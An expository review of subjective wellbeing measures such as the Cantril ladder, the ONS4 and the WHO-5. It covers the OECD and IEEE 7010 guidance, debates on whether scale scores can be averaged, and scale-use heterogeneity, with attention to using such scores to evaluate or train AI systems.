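# Subjective wellbeing scales as measures and objectives for AI systems: validity and comparability

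## The scales and their use in judging AI systems

Subjective wellbeing is how people judge and experience their own lives, as they report it. Psychologists, economists and statistical offices measure it with short survey questions, most of which people answer with a number from 0 to 10. Many governments now collect these answers every year. Some engineers and researchers have proposed judging artificial intelligence (AI) systems by whether the people who use them or live with their effects report better lives. Whether this is a sound test depends on what the numbers measure and on how they can be distorted when people rate their lives and when researchers average the ratings across a population.

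Most official measurement of subjective wellbeing follows guidelines from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly high-income countries. The first edition appeared in 2013, after a commission led by Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi urged governments to look beyond gross domestic product. The opening chapter of the second edition, *Measuring subjective well-being* (2025), divides subjective wellbeing into three components. Life evaluation is a person's considered judgement of their life, or of some part of it. Affect means feelings, such as happiness or anxiety, over a short stated period. Eudaimonia is the sense of living well, in that what one does has meaning and one is competent and free to act. The definition excludes many other self-reports, such as trust in government and whether a household can pay its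 bills.

### The Cantril ladder, the ONS4 and the WHO-5

The social researcher Hadley Cantril published his ladder in 1965 as the "Self-Anchoring Striving Scale". Interviewers ask people to picture a ladder with steps numbered 0 to 10, where the top stands for "the best possible life for you" and the bottom for the worst. People then say which step they are on now and, in many surveys, which step they expect to be on in about five years. "Self-anchoring" means that each respondent decides what the best and worst possible lives would be. This lets people apply their own values, but two people who both choose step 6 may be picturing quite different best and worst lives.

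The polling company Gallup uses the ladder in its World Poll of more than 150 countries and classes it as a measure of life evaluation. It says that ladder answers correlate substantially with income, whereas reports of daily feelings are more closely related to things like time spent with other people. If one AI system raises earnings and another gives people more time with friends, the choice of scale could therefore determine which looks better. Gallup also counts respondents as "thriving" if they rate their present life at 7 or above and their future at 8 or above, "suffering" if they rate both at 4 or below, and "struggling" otherwise. Someone whose rating of their present life rises from 5 to 6 raises the national mean but remains "struggling".

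The ONS4 are four questions that the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) added to its Annual Population Survey in April 2011, as part of a programme to judge national progress by more than headline economic figures. The ONS's *Personal well-being user guide* gives the wording. Interviewers first ask "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", which is a life evaluation. They then ask how far people feel that "the things you do in your life are worthwhile", which is a eudaimonic question. The last two questions, on how happy and how anxious people felt yesterday, cover affect. People answer all four on a scale from 0, "not at all", to 10, "completely".

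The ONS advises against combining the answers, because each covers a distinct aspect of wellbeing. A plain sum would also make no sense, since a high score is bad on the anxiety question but good on the other three. The ONS publishes the mean for each question and the share of people in each band. An answer of 0 to 4 counts as low on the three positive questions, and 6 to 10 counts as high on anxiety. An evaluation of an AI product that reports a single "ONS4 score" is therefore not using the questions as the ONS intends.

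The WHO-5 comes from medicine. It descends from a 28-item World Health Organization scale, according to the INSPQ's *World Health Organization Well-Being Index (WHO-5)*, an information sheet from Quebec's public health institute. The WHO's Regional Office for Europe first used the short form in 1998, in a project on measuring wellbeing in primary health care. Respondents read five positive statements and report how often each was true of them over the past two weeks. The OECD's *Core and extended survey modules* (2025), the guidelines' second chapter, sets out the scoring, which an invented respondent can illustrate:

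| Statement (shortened) | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful and in good spirits | Most of the time | 4 |
| Calm and relaxed | More than half the time | 3 |
| Active and vigorous | Less than half the time | 2 |
| Woke up fresh and rested | Some of the time | 1 |
| Daily life full of interesting things | Most of the time | 4 |

"All of the time" would count as 5 and "at no time" as 0. The values add up to 14, and multiplying by 4 gives a score of 56 on a scale from 0 to 100. If the respondent skips one statement, there is no score.

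WHO-5 scores range from 0 to 100 but can take only 26 different values, because one step on one statement moves the total by 4 points. *A New Mental Health Mobile App for Well-Being and Stress Reduction*, a randomised trial among working women, takes 10 points as the threshold for a clinically relevant change. An individual needs a change of three steps, or 12 points, to reach that threshold, since two steps make only 8. If the respondent above dropped two steps, their score would fall to 48, which is below the OECD's cutoff of 50 for low positive mental health, but the change would not count as clinically relevant. Group averages are not limited to multiples of 4 and can change by any amount.

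The five statements mostly measure affect, over a longer window than the "yesterday" of the ONS questions. *Cross-National Validation of the WHO-5 Well-Being Index Within Adolescent Populations*, a study covering 43 countries, calls the WHO-5 a measure of hedonic wellbeing, meaning pleasant feeling. The OECD classes it under population mental health, because its two-week window picks up persistent moods rather than the mood of a single day. None of the statements is about life as a whole, so a cheerful, rested person whose career has collapsed could answer both scales accurately and score 80 on the WHO-5 but choose step 4 of the ladder.

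### What the OECD recommends

The 2025 guidelines cut the core set of questions for statistical offices from five to three. The main one is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", which an office should use if it has room for only one question. The set keeps the worthwhile question and adds "Over the past 7 days, how would you rate your pain on average?", answered from 0 (no pain) to 10 (the worst imaginable). The three questions take about a minute.

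A question about pain replaced three questions on how happy, worried and depressed people had felt the day before. In the annex to the guidelines, the OECD (2025) explains that it still considers those three questions valid, but that they need large samples to average out unusual days. It also says that pain is one example of an affective state and does not represent affect in general. Statistical offices that want to measure the feelings can add a separate module, which the OECD considers unsuitable for surveys of fewer than 2,000 people and would prefer to see used with 5,000. Trials of apps often enrol a few hundred. Random assignment keeps unusual days from favouring one arm of a trial on average, but those days still add noise.

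OECD countries have adopted standard measures of life satisfaction more widely than those of other aspects of subjective wellbeing. By 2023, close to 90% of them collected life satisfaction in nationally representative household surveys, and over 80% did so annually. Of 27 national wellbeing initiatives, 20 included some subjective measure. *Subjective well-being measurement*, Mahoney's stocktake and the source of these figures, found that countries had converged on a standard life satisfaction question, while their measures of affect and eudaimonia still differed. Only seven members regularly used the recommended worthwhile question. Anyone who wants to compare an AI system's users with a national benchmark will therefore find one for life satisfaction in almost every OECD country, but much less often for anything else. The OECD's life evaluation module does not include the ladder, although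 it remains the usual basis for worldwide rankings.

### From national statistics to AI systems

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that writes technical standards, brought such indicators into AI assessment with IEEE 7010-2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), who belonged to the working group that wrote it, describe it in *IEEE 7010*. IEEE 7010-2020 is a voluntary "recommended practice", which the IEEE ranks as stronger than a guide but weaker than a full standard. A full standard would set requirements that adherents must meet.

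Its core is a wellbeing impact assessment. An organisation starts by writing down what its system does, who uses it, whom else it touches and what good or harm it might bring, and then puts similar questions to users and other affected people. From the answers it builds a dashboard of indicators across twelve domains:

- affect, psychological wellbeing and satisfaction with life
- health, education and work
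- community, culture and government
- economy, environment and human settlements

For each indicator, the organisation records the source, the reason for choosing it, the domain and any changes to the wording. It then collects baseline data from users and from a statistically similar population, and collects the data again once people have been using the system. It uses the results to change the design, then repeats the cycle.

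The comparison group is the method's weak point. People who start using a companion chatbot may differ from people of the same age and income who do not, perhaps in being lonelier, and choosing a similar population does not remove that difference the way random assignment does. Schiff and colleagues concede that it is hard to tie a change in wellbeing to a particular product, but conclude that assessors should refine the method instead of giving it up. They had no case studies to offer in 2020, and the OECD's *IEEE 7010-2020* entry, in an online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, lists no use case either. IEEE 7010 is therefore better evidence of what its authors think an assessment should contain than of how well such an assessment works.

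As to particular scales, the IEEE's *The State of Well-being Metrics (An Introduction)*, a guide from its initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems, names the Cantril ladder and the four ONS questions. It also names several longer instruments from psychology:

- the Satisfaction with Life Scale, for life evaluation
- the Scale of Positive and Negative Experience, for affect
- the Ryff scales and the PERMA Profiler, for flourishing

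The WHO-5 is not on its list of common psychological measures, but some clinical trials of digital products use it, including the trial of the app for working women.

The IEEE guide credits its main authority, the OECD's 2013 guidelines, with "definitively settling" whether wellbeing can be measured. The OECD wrote in those guidelines that it did not aim to provide the "final word". IEEE 7010 also lets organisations adapt an indicator to their product, while the OECD tells survey designers to use its questions exactly as written. A firm that changes "your life nowadays" to "your life since you began using the assistant" may get a more relevant answer, but it can no longer compare that answer with any national figure.

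### Four uses of a score

People put wellbeing scores to four different uses, and a scale that serves one of them well can fail at another.

*Monitoring* follows one population over time. The ONS designed its questions largely for this purpose, and Gallup's *Life Evaluation Index* tracks the world's population. In one undated reading of the index, 29% of people were thriving, 60% struggling and 12% suffering. Monitoring would show whether life satisfaction fell as chatbots spread, but not whether chatbots caused the fall.

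*Comparing groups* sets two populations side by side at one time: Denmark and Japan, say, or heavy and light users of a product.

*Estimating an effect* means measuring the difference a system makes compared with what would have happened without it. Randomised trials are the cleanest way to do this. The What Works Centre for Wellbeing's *A rapid review of wellbeing impact evaluations using ONS4 measures* collects studies that use the ONS questions to estimate the effects of various programmes.

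A scale *serves as an objective* when developers build a system to increase scores on it. For example, they might train a recommender system to raise its users' weekly life satisfaction ratings. IEEE 7010 is a step towards this use, because its indicators feed back into design. But under IEEE 7010, people read a dashboard of many indicators and decide what to change, whereas automated training on a single score leaves out the other indicators and the human decision. Cantril, the ONS and the WHO designed their scales for other purposes.

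### From a life to a number

A person has to turn a life into a number, and the rule by which they do it is their reporting function. In its simplest form it is a straight line:

*r* = *a* + *b·w* + *e*

Here *r* is the score the person reports and *w* is their actual wellbeing, which nobody else can observe. The shifter *a* raises or lowers all of the person's answers, the stretcher *b* sets how widely they are spread, and *e* is random error from causes such as a slip or a passing mood.

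Suppose that Ana has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, that Ben has *a* = 2 and *b* = 0.6, and that there is no error. When both have a wellbeing of 7, Ana reports 7 and Ben reports 6.2. When both have a wellbeing of 3, Ana reports 3 and Ben reports 3.8. Ben therefore looks worse off than Ana at the higher level and better off at the lower one, although their wellbeing is equal in both cases. Researchers cannot work out *a*, *b* and *w* from a single answer, so they have turned to calibration questions, whose true answer is the same for everyone.

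The formula gives exact meaning to four words that discussions of these scales often blur.

**Validity** is how well the score reflects the wellbeing it is meant to measure. In a valid scale, *b* is clearly above zero and little besides *w* systematically affects *r*.

Scores are **comparable** across people, groups or dates when *a* and *b* are the same for all of them, so that the same level of wellbeing gets the same score on average.

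**Reliability** is the share of the variation in scores that does not come from *e*. *Sense of coherence, mental well-being and perceived preoperative hospital and surgery related stress*, a study of surgical patients, cites a reliability of 0.81 for the WHO-5 when people answer it twice, so roughly a fifth of the variation did not carry over. Some of that fifth may have been real change. A reliable scale can still produce scores that are not comparable, because Ben has the same habits every time he answers.

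**Sensitivity** is a scale's capacity to register a real change of a given size. It depends on how large *b* times the change in *w* is relative to the ordinary scatter of scores. Clinicians also use the word for the share of people with a condition whom a test identifies. *Supportive Text Messaging and Peer Support for Patients*, a trial among people leaving psychiatric hospital, uses this clinical sense when it gives the WHO-5 a sensitivity of 93% for depression. That figure does not show whether the index would register a modest improvement in someone's wellbeing over a month.

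Each use requires different assumptions about *a* and *b*. Monitoring works despite the gap between Ana and Ben as long as neither changes how they use the scale and the survey keeps reaching the same mix of people. Comparing groups requires *a* and *b* to be alike, on average, in both groups. A randomised trial balances the shifters between its arms, so they drop out of the expected difference, but the stretchers do not. If a system raises Ana's wellbeing by 1 and lowers Ben's by 1.5, their reports change by +1 and −0.9. The average report rises by 0.05 while average wellbeing falls by 0.25, so the system passes a test it should fail. This example is constructed, and the risk in practice depends on how much stretchers vary and whether they correlate with the system's effects.

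When the score is the objective, the problem is worse, because training on *r* rewards a higher *a*, or asking the question when people are in a good mood, as much as it rewards a higher *w*.

Using a straight line means assuming that the step from 3 to 4 is the same gain in wellbeing as the step from 7 to 8. The OECD prefers numbered answers to worded ones partly because numbers encourage people to treat the intervals as equal, which gives some reason to hope that they do. The WHO-5 lacks this advantage because its answers are worded, yet its scoring counts the step from "at no time" to "some of the time" as one point, the same as the step from "most of the time" to "all of the time".

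## Whether scores can be averaged

A scale is ordinal if its numbers give only an order. On an ordinal wellbeing scale, a person at 7 is better off than a person at 6, but the scores don't show by how much. A scale is cardinal if equal differences between its numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, as degrees on a thermometer do. Averaging requires a cardinal scale because it treats every one-point step as the same size.

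Ranked answers alone cannot show that the steps between points on a scale are equal. If answers give only an order, a researcher could relabel 3, 4 and 5 as 3, 4 and 10 without contradicting any of them. Every relabelling that keeps the order (a monotonic transformation) fits the answers equally well, but some can change which of two groups has the higher mean.

Suppose that half of group A answer 2 and half answer 9, while everyone in group B answers 5. A's mean is 5.5 and B's is 5. If we take the square root of every score, A's scores become 1.41 and 3, with a mean of about 2.21, and B's become 2.24, so B is now ahead. The square root keeps everyone in the same order and only shrinks the steps near the top of the scale relative to those near the bottom.

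A transformation milder than the square root can also reverse the order in this example. B comes out ahead if the three steps from 2 to 5 represent a larger total difference in wellbeing than the four steps from 5 to 9. This requires the lower steps to be, on average, more than a third larger than the upper ones.

Other comparisons hold under every relabelling. If half of group C answer 5 and half answer 9, C's average is always higher than B's, because nobody in C is below anyone in B. More generally, one group stays ahead if, at every point on the scale, at least as large a share of its members as of the other group's score that high or higher. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. A does not dominate B, because it has more people at both the top and the bottom.

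Medians also hold up under relabelling, because the same person stays in the middle. But the median leaves out most of what an evaluator wants to know. If a population's median is 7, a system could raise the lowest-scoring tenth from 1 to 4 without changing the median.

### Bond and Lang's theorem

Bond and Lang (2019), in *The sad truth about happiness scales*, treat happiness as a continuous quantity and each answer, such as "pretty happy", as an interval of it. They prove that even if everyone puts the boundaries between answers in the same places, ordered answers almost never determine which of two groups has the higher mean happiness unless the researcher also assumes something about how happiness is distributed.

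For example, a survey with the answers "low", "middle" and "high" shows which interval each person is in, but not where in it. To be certain that group A has a higher mean than group B, a researcher has to check the case least favourable to A, in which A's members are all at the lower edges of their intervals and B's members are all at the upper edges of theirs. Nobody in A can have answered "low", because that interval has no floor and one very unhappy person could pull A's mean below B's. Nobody in B can have answered "high", because that interval has no ceiling. The share of A answering "high" also has to be at least as large as the share of B answering "middle", because in this worst case those two sets of people are at the boundary between "middle" and "high", and everyone else is at the boundary between "low" and "middle".

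In a companion paper of data analyses, also called *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* (2018), Bond and Lang found no pair of groups in real surveys that met these conditions. In the World Values Survey, none of the 1,300 Malaysian respondents said they were "not at all happy". Every other country had people in every category, so even Malaysia could not be ranked against any of them.

Researchers usually get round this by assuming that happiness follows a normal, bell-shaped curve in each group. Bond and Lang show that the resulting ranking is secure only if the groups have exactly equal variances. Otherwise, a researcher can stretch the top of the scale by replacing each happiness level *h* with e^(*ch*), where *c* sets how strong the stretching is. A group with mean *μ* and variance *σ*² then has a new mean of

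exp(*cμ* + *c*²*σ*²/2)

The variance now adds to the mean, and counts for more as *c* grows. Two groups tie when

*c* = 2(*μ*A − *μ*B) / (*σ*B² − *σ*A²)

If A has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and B has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 1.4, they tie at *c* = 1, and B leads at any higher value. When the group with the higher mean also has the higher variance, a mirror-image transformation that stretches the bottom of the scale can also reverse the ranking.

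Bond and Lang used these transformations to reverse nine well-known findings about national income, age, inflation and unemployment, country rankings, the Moving to Opportunity housing programme, marriage, children, women's declining happiness, and disability. In the country rankings, Nigeria came first when they strongly stretched the top of the scale and last when they stretched the bottom, although Mexico and Uzbekistan stayed in the top ten throughout.

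The estimated harm of unemployment relative to inflation, which matters for policy, depends on the assumed distribution of happiness. Under a normal distribution, one percentage point of unemployment lowered life satisfaction 1.73 times as much as one point of inflation. Mildly stretching the top of the distribution (*c* = 0.375) made the two equally harmful, while stretching the bottom raised the ratio to about 2.1. When Bond and Lang assumed that happiness was about as skewed as American incomes, unemployment appeared to raise average happiness, though the estimate was not statistically significant.

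They note that incomes and wealth are skewed, and argue that a skewed distribution is no less valid for happiness than a bell curve. That is a weak argument for treating these reversals as likely, because incomes are skewed for reasons that have nothing to do with how people space the answers to a survey question. The theorem shows that a reversal is possible, but judging whether it is plausible requires evidence on how people use scales.

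### How uneven the steps would have to be

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, showed that relabelling the scale can reverse an effect only if the effect moves people up in one part of the scale and down in another. They test for this by cutting the scale between each pair of neighbouring answers and estimating the effect on the share of people above each cut. If the share rises at every cut, no relabelling can turn the effect negative.

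They applied it to the Easterlin Paradox, the observation that richer people within a country report more happiness but economic growth does not seem to raise the country's average. In the US General Social Survey from 1973 to 2006, the shares of people who were "very happy" and "not too happy" both fell as national income per head rose, and more people gave the middle answer, "pretty happy".

Whether economic growth appears to raise or lower mean happiness depends on the assumed gaps between the three answers. If the answers count as 1, 2 and 3, growth has a small negative effect, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect disappears if the gap between "not too happy" and "pretty happy" is 2.11 times the gap between "pretty happy" and "very happy", and becomes positive at higher ratios. Kaiser and Vendrik concede that such a ratio may be intuitively plausible. But the positive effect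 never became statistically significant, even when they reduced the upper gap to zero.

Bond and Lang did find a significant positive effect in the same survey, by stretching the bottom of the scale until happiness was slightly more skewed than American incomes. Their method lets income change happiness within an answer category, such as among people who all say "pretty happy". Kaiser and Vendrik call such reversals "highly speculative", because the answers contain no evidence of what happens inside a category. The complaint is fair, but the answers also contain no evidence against such changes.

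Two kinds of data can help show how happiness varies among people who give the same answer. Liu and Netzer (2023) proposed using response times, since people tend to answer faster when their happiness lies further from the boundary between two answers. Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, asked people to rate their life satisfaction both in whole steps and on a continuous scale, and obtained nearly identical regression results from the two. This suggests that variation within categories does little to distort results on an 11-point scale. It is less reassuring about the three-answer questions behind many of the findings that Bond and Lang reversed.

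### Testing the published results

Kaiser and Lepinteur also tested how much of the literature depends on assuming that the steps of a scale are equal. They reran all 1,610 relevant regressions from 73 papers published in leading economics journals between 2010 and 2025, which gave 28,522 coefficients. For each coefficient, they searched for the least uneven spacing of the scale that would reverse its sign.

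Their measure of unevenness, *C*, is the standard deviation of the gaps between neighbouring scale points, divided by its largest possible value. *C* is 0 when all the gaps are equal and 1 when a single gap takes up the whole scale. Taking square roots on a 0 to 10 scale gives a *C* of about 0.25. The least uneven spacing that would tie groups A and B has a *C* of about 0.04.

An April 2026 survey of 1,127 adults in the United States and the UK measured how unevenly people space the numbers on a life satisfaction scale. Participants first answered the life satisfaction question. They then saw a line with a slider for each number from 0 to 10 and moved the sliders until the distances matched how they had understood the scale. The end points were fixed, and the other sliders started in random positions so that the starting layout would not suggest equal spacing.

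Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average *C* was 0.174 (95% confidence interval 0.161 to 0.187). About 36% said they had wanted the steps to be exactly equal. Roughly another third had a *C* below 0.2, and very few had one above 0.5.

The slider task is demanding, and it asks people to describe a mental process they may never have thought about. Careless answers could also inflate the result, because the random starting positions alone would have produced an average of about 0.3. Other methods gave similar or lower values. In one, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then gave it in ordinary units, which let the researchers compare the steps with real distances. *C* was about 0.14 for height and 0.17 to 0.24 for weight. There is also behavioural evidence from Kaiser and Oswald (2022), who found that satisfaction scores predict quitting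 in a nearly linear way.

The steps are therefore not exactly equal in size, but treating them as equal is a reasonable approximation. Education and ethnicity had small associations with *C*, and the participants' characteristics together explained less than 6% of its variation. If people's departures from equal spacing are mostly idiosyncratic, some will cancel out in a large group.

Kaiser and Lepinteur took values of *C* between 0.15 and 0.20 as plausible and re-examined the published results. About 60% of the coefficients can change sign if any order-preserving spacing is allowed, and about 25% can within the plausible range. An earlier version of the paper, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), gives the second figure as about 20%.

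The 25% figure is less alarming than it sounds because 81% of the coefficients belong to control variables that the original papers never printed. Plausible spacing reversed almost none of the estimates that were significant at the 5% level and on which the papers based their conclusions. Estimates from natural experiments and randomised trials were also less prone to reversal than those from other designs, even when they were no more precise.

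Changing the assumed spacing between response options removes an estimate's statistical significance more easily than it reverses its direction. About 85% of the estimates with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 lost their significance under some plausible spacing, while 95% of those with *p*-values below 0.001 stayed significant at the 5% level whatever the spacing. If a trial of an AI system finds an effect on life satisfaction with *p* = 0.03, that result could therefore lose its significance under a slightly different spacing.

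Effect sizes were the least robust results. Policy analysts often divide the effect of unemployment on life satisfaction by the effect of income to estimate how much money would make up for losing a job. Using data from 1.2 million Americans and assuming equal steps between scale points, Kaiser and Lepinteur calculated that someone on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 a year. With a *C* of 0.20, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000. A claim that one AI assistant does twice as much good as another would have the same weakness, even if both clearly help.

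Other survey measures used in economics have the same problem. Among coefficients published in the five leading economics journals, changing the assumed spacing between response options could reverse the sign of 41% of those for wellbeing, 56% for risk attitudes and 58% for trust.

### Equal steps and equal weight

If the steps on the scale were exactly equal, group A would really have more wellbeing per person than group B, but someone might still prefer B because nobody in it scores 2. That preference is a moral judgement and does not depend on any claim about how people answer surveys.

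Taking the square root of scores before averaging them can express two different ideas. One is that moving from 2 to 3 is a larger change in wellbeing than moving from 8 to 9. The other is that the two changes are equally large, but the first matters more because it happens to someone who is worse off. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, but slider tasks and response times are evidence only about how large the changes are.

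Bond and Lang treat stretching the bottom of the scale as equivalent to giving the least happy people more weight in social decisions. Kaiser and Vendrik rightly insist that the two are different. If the two are conflated, an evaluator who rejects a plain average for reasons of fairness seems to be disputing the data.

A WELLBY, short for Wellbeing-Adjusted Life Year, is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. Every point counts equally, wherever on the scale it falls and whoever receives it. Raising ten people by one point for a year therefore produces 10 WELLBYs, and so does raising two people by five points. The unit resembles the quality-adjusted life year that health economists use to compare treatments, but it covers life satisfaction as a whole.

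Some economists defend averaging scores by arguing, as the OECD does, that numbering the steps encourages people to treat them as equal. Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, reply that people can perceive the steps as equal and still not value them equally. They tested this by surveying 300 UK adults on 9 April 2025, and *Social Indicators Research* published the study in 2026.

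Participants read about five fictional people whose jobs, relationships and physical fitness ranged from excellent to very poor. The median ratings of these lives were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Participants then made two kinds of choice:

- In the personal choices, they imagined a medical decision between a life they were certain to have and a gamble that might bring a better or a worse one.
- In the policy choices, they chose for a whole population between the same life for everyone and an unequal outcome that left some people better off and others worse off. They knew that the policy would affect them, but not whether they would gain or lose.

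The chance of the worse outcome started at 1 in 2 and fell in stages to 1 in a million, until the participant accepted. Someone who is indifferent at a chance *p* satisfies

*U*(certain life) = *p* · *U*(worse life) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(better life)

where *U* is the value that they place on each life. It follows that the loss weighs (1 − *p*)/*p* times as much as the gain. At *p* = 1/2 the two weigh the same, and at *p* = 1/10 the loss weighs nine times as much.

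For personal choices between neighbouring lives, the median ratio was 2.2, which corresponds to accepting about a 1 in 3 chance of loss. For policy choices that did not involve death, it was 6.1, or about a 1 in 7 chance. Excluding the gambles with death, 79% of participants were averse to personal risk and 87% to inequality. Neither attitude was clearly related to political views.

Cooper and colleagues then asked what single score, if everyone in the UK had it, would be as good as the actual spread of scores in 2023. The actual mean was 7.45. The answer varied with the choices they used and with how they combined the participants' values:

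| Choices | Participants' values combined by | Equally good score for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Personal risk | Mean | 6.99 |
| Personal risk | Median | 6.80 |
| Inequality | Mean | 6.53 |
| Inequality | Median | 5.69 |

In the last row, the typical participant would give up almost 1.8 points of average life satisfaction to make everyone equal. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because the median participant cared so much about avoiding the lowest scores that differences between higher scores hardly mattered. Cooper and colleagues note that losing 0.9 points and losing 1.8 were almost the same to this person.

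People also tend to overweight small probabilities, and the experiment used very small ones. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for this with typical values from earlier research, the gap between the mean and the equally good score shrank to between 0.30 and 0.74 points. A more extreme correction left a gap of at most 0.36 points. Both corrections extrapolate well beyond the probabilities anyone has tested, so the size of the gap remains uncertain.

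If the step from 2 to 4 is a larger gain in wellbeing than the step from 8 to 10, people would refuse these gambles even if they did not mind risk or inequality. Within either kind of choice, the experiment cannot separate the effect of uneven steps from that of aversion to risk or inequality. But the choices about personal risk and the choices about inequality used the same five lives, so uneven steps should affect both alike. They therefore cannot easily explain why 73% of participants were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. Some of that difference may reflect ordinary caution about gambling with other people's lives.

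Cooper and colleagues conclude that mean life satisfaction is not an adequate summary of a population's wellbeing, and they suggest adjusting the WELLBY. They also recommend that AI systems that need such valuations operate only under human supervision. The weights can determine which of two systems looks better. If one system raises ten people from 8 to 9 for a year and another raises eight people from 2 to 3, the first produces 10 WELLBYs and the second 8, but the second does more good by the median participant's valuations.

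## How people differ in their use of the same scale

Adding up WELLBYs assumes that one point represents the same amount of wellbeing for everyone. This assumption can fail even if everyone spaces the numbers from 0 to 10 evenly, because people differ in how high they place their answers (the shifter) and how widely they spread them (the stretcher). Researchers call these differences scale-use heterogeneity and measure them with calibration questions.

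### Finding a person's shifter and stretcher

Suppose that a survey shows people three grey circles and asks how dark each one is, from 0 to 100. The average ratings are 30, 50 and 70, but Carla's are 40, 52 and 64. Each time the average rises by 20, hers rises by only 12, so her stretcher is 12/20, or 0.6. Extending her line down to an average rating of 0 gives a shifter of 22:

Carla's rating = 22 + 0.6 × average rating

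Suppose also that Carla uses the scale the same way for her own life and rates her life satisfaction at 70. An average person in her situation would then report (70 − 22)/0.6 = 80. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, call this figure common-scale wellbeing. They avoid calling it "true" wellbeing because that would imply a value judgement about which figure should count, which requires further philosophical assumptions. The calculation only translates Carla's numbers into the average person's. If everybody crowds all the good lives into the numbers above 70, those lives will be crowded together in the translated scores too, so the method can make people's scores comparable without showing that each step on the scale represents the same difference in wellbeing.

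A shifter of 22 means that Carla would give a 22 to something the average person rates 0, but such things rarely come up. The researchers therefore measure the shift near 60, where, in their data, the level of people's answers is unrelated to how widely they spread them. Carla would give a 58 to something the average person rates 60, so her shifter under this definition is −2.

Correcting every user's score like this would be very unreliable. If a few careless answers made Carla's stretcher look like 0.4 instead of 0.6, with the same rating for the middle circle, her corrected life satisfaction would rise from 80 to 95. An error of 0.2 would be ordinary, since the typical standard error of a person's stretcher was 0.27 even with 18 calibration questions. The researchers instead correct averages, variances and regression results for large groups, in which individual errors matter less.

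### Vignettes and grey circles

Gary King and colleagues proposed anchoring vignettes in 2004, and Arie Kapteyn and colleagues later suggested using them for subjective wellbeing. Respondents read a description of a fictional person and rate that person on the same scale they use for themselves. If Ana gives the fictional person a 7 and Ben gives the same person a 5, a researcher concludes that Ben is the stricter judge and adjusts the two self-ratings accordingly.

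The method rests on two assumptions:

- **Response consistency:** people use the scale in the same way for the fictional person as for themselves.
- **Vignette equivalence:** everyone perceives the fictional person's situation in the same way, apart from random error.

The economist Angus Deaton and others have doubted the second assumption. A vignette of a few sentences omits most of a person's life, and respondents may fill in the rest from their own lives. People also differ in empathy, and those whose lives are unlike the one described may be unable to imagine it fully. Suppose the vignette mentions a steady job and a bad back. A rich respondent may picture a comfortable house and a poor respondent may picture unpaid bills, so the rich respondent gives the higher rating. The correction would treat the higher rating as generous use of the scale and lower the rich respondent's own score,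 which would hide part of a real difference in wellbeing between the two.

Deaton also pointed out a way to test response consistency. People who read about someone whose situation matches their own should give that person the same score they give themselves.

Visual calibration questions leave respondents no missing details to imagine. Benjamin and colleagues asked people to rate the darkness of circles, the curviness of lines and the size of a region on an imaginary continent. Screens and eyesight vary, but probably not with how well people's lives are going. However, someone may use a 0 to 100 scale differently for shades of grey than for happiness.

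Caspar Kaiser, whose work with Lepinteur measured how people space the scale, described this as a trade-off at a workshop on wellbeing measures in March 2026. He considers response consistency easier to defend for life satisfaction vignettes and common perception easier to defend for pictures, according to the *Workshop Summary* (2026) from The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research. Daniel Benjamin replied that filling in gaps in a vignette does less harm than he and his co-authors had feared, and invalidates the correction only if respondents ignore the vignette entirely and rate their own lives.

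### What 3,358 people did with the scale

Benjamin and colleagues recruited people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks, between June and December 2022. Of the 5,970 who completed the survey, they kept 3,358 who had answered the main demographic questions and passed strict quality checks. Each person rated 33 aspects of their wellbeing and answered 18 calibration questions, of which nine were visual and nine were vignettes about memory, access to information, and living free of crime and violence.

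Four of the 33 wellbeing questions followed the ONS4, with some changes. Respondents thought about the past year and answered on a slider from 0 to 100. They rated "You not feeling anxious" instead of anxiety, so a higher score meant better wellbeing on all four.

People who gave the pictures higher ratings also tended to rate their lives more highly, although the darkness of a circle is unrelated to how their lives are going. The correlation was only 0.12, both for the level of the ratings and for how widely people spread them. With the vignettes, the correlations rose to 0.39 for level and 0.46 for spread. People may use the scale more similarly for vignettes and self-ratings than for pictures and self-ratings, or they may have read their own circumstances into the vignettes.

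The survey had asked respondents to imagine everything else in their life as it was. A follow-up dropped that instruction and used vignettes about other people's lives, and the correlations with respondents' own wellbeing hardly changed. The researchers took this to mean that respondents fill in the gaps in a vignette from their own lives to a similar extent with or without the instruction.

The estimated stretchers varied widely, with 95% of them between 0.4 and 1.6. If two people at the ends of that range each gained one point of common-scale wellbeing, one would report a gain of 0.4 points and the other 1.6. The shifters had a standard deviation of about 8 points on the 100-point scale.

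Age, income, religion and the other recorded characteristics explained only 7% of the variation in shifters and 14% of the variation in stretchers. Comparing only people of the same age, sex and income therefore leaves most differences in scale use in place.

To test how consistently people use scales across subjects, the researchers gave 701 of the respondents 388 calibration questions on 60 subjects. About three fifths of the differences in scale use were common across questions. The share rose to about three quarters when they excluded the pictures and the vignettes about matters such as government corruption, though shared habits of projection could have inflated that figure. A correction based on general habits therefore misses about two fifths of the differences, on average.

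The habits also lasted. When 2,472 people answered the original 18 questions again, typically seven weeks later, 55% of the variation in shifters and 89% of the variation in stretchers persisted. Economists often follow the same people over several years and subtract each person's usual score. This removes any constant shifter, but it doesn't remove the part of the shifter that changes or correct for the stretcher.

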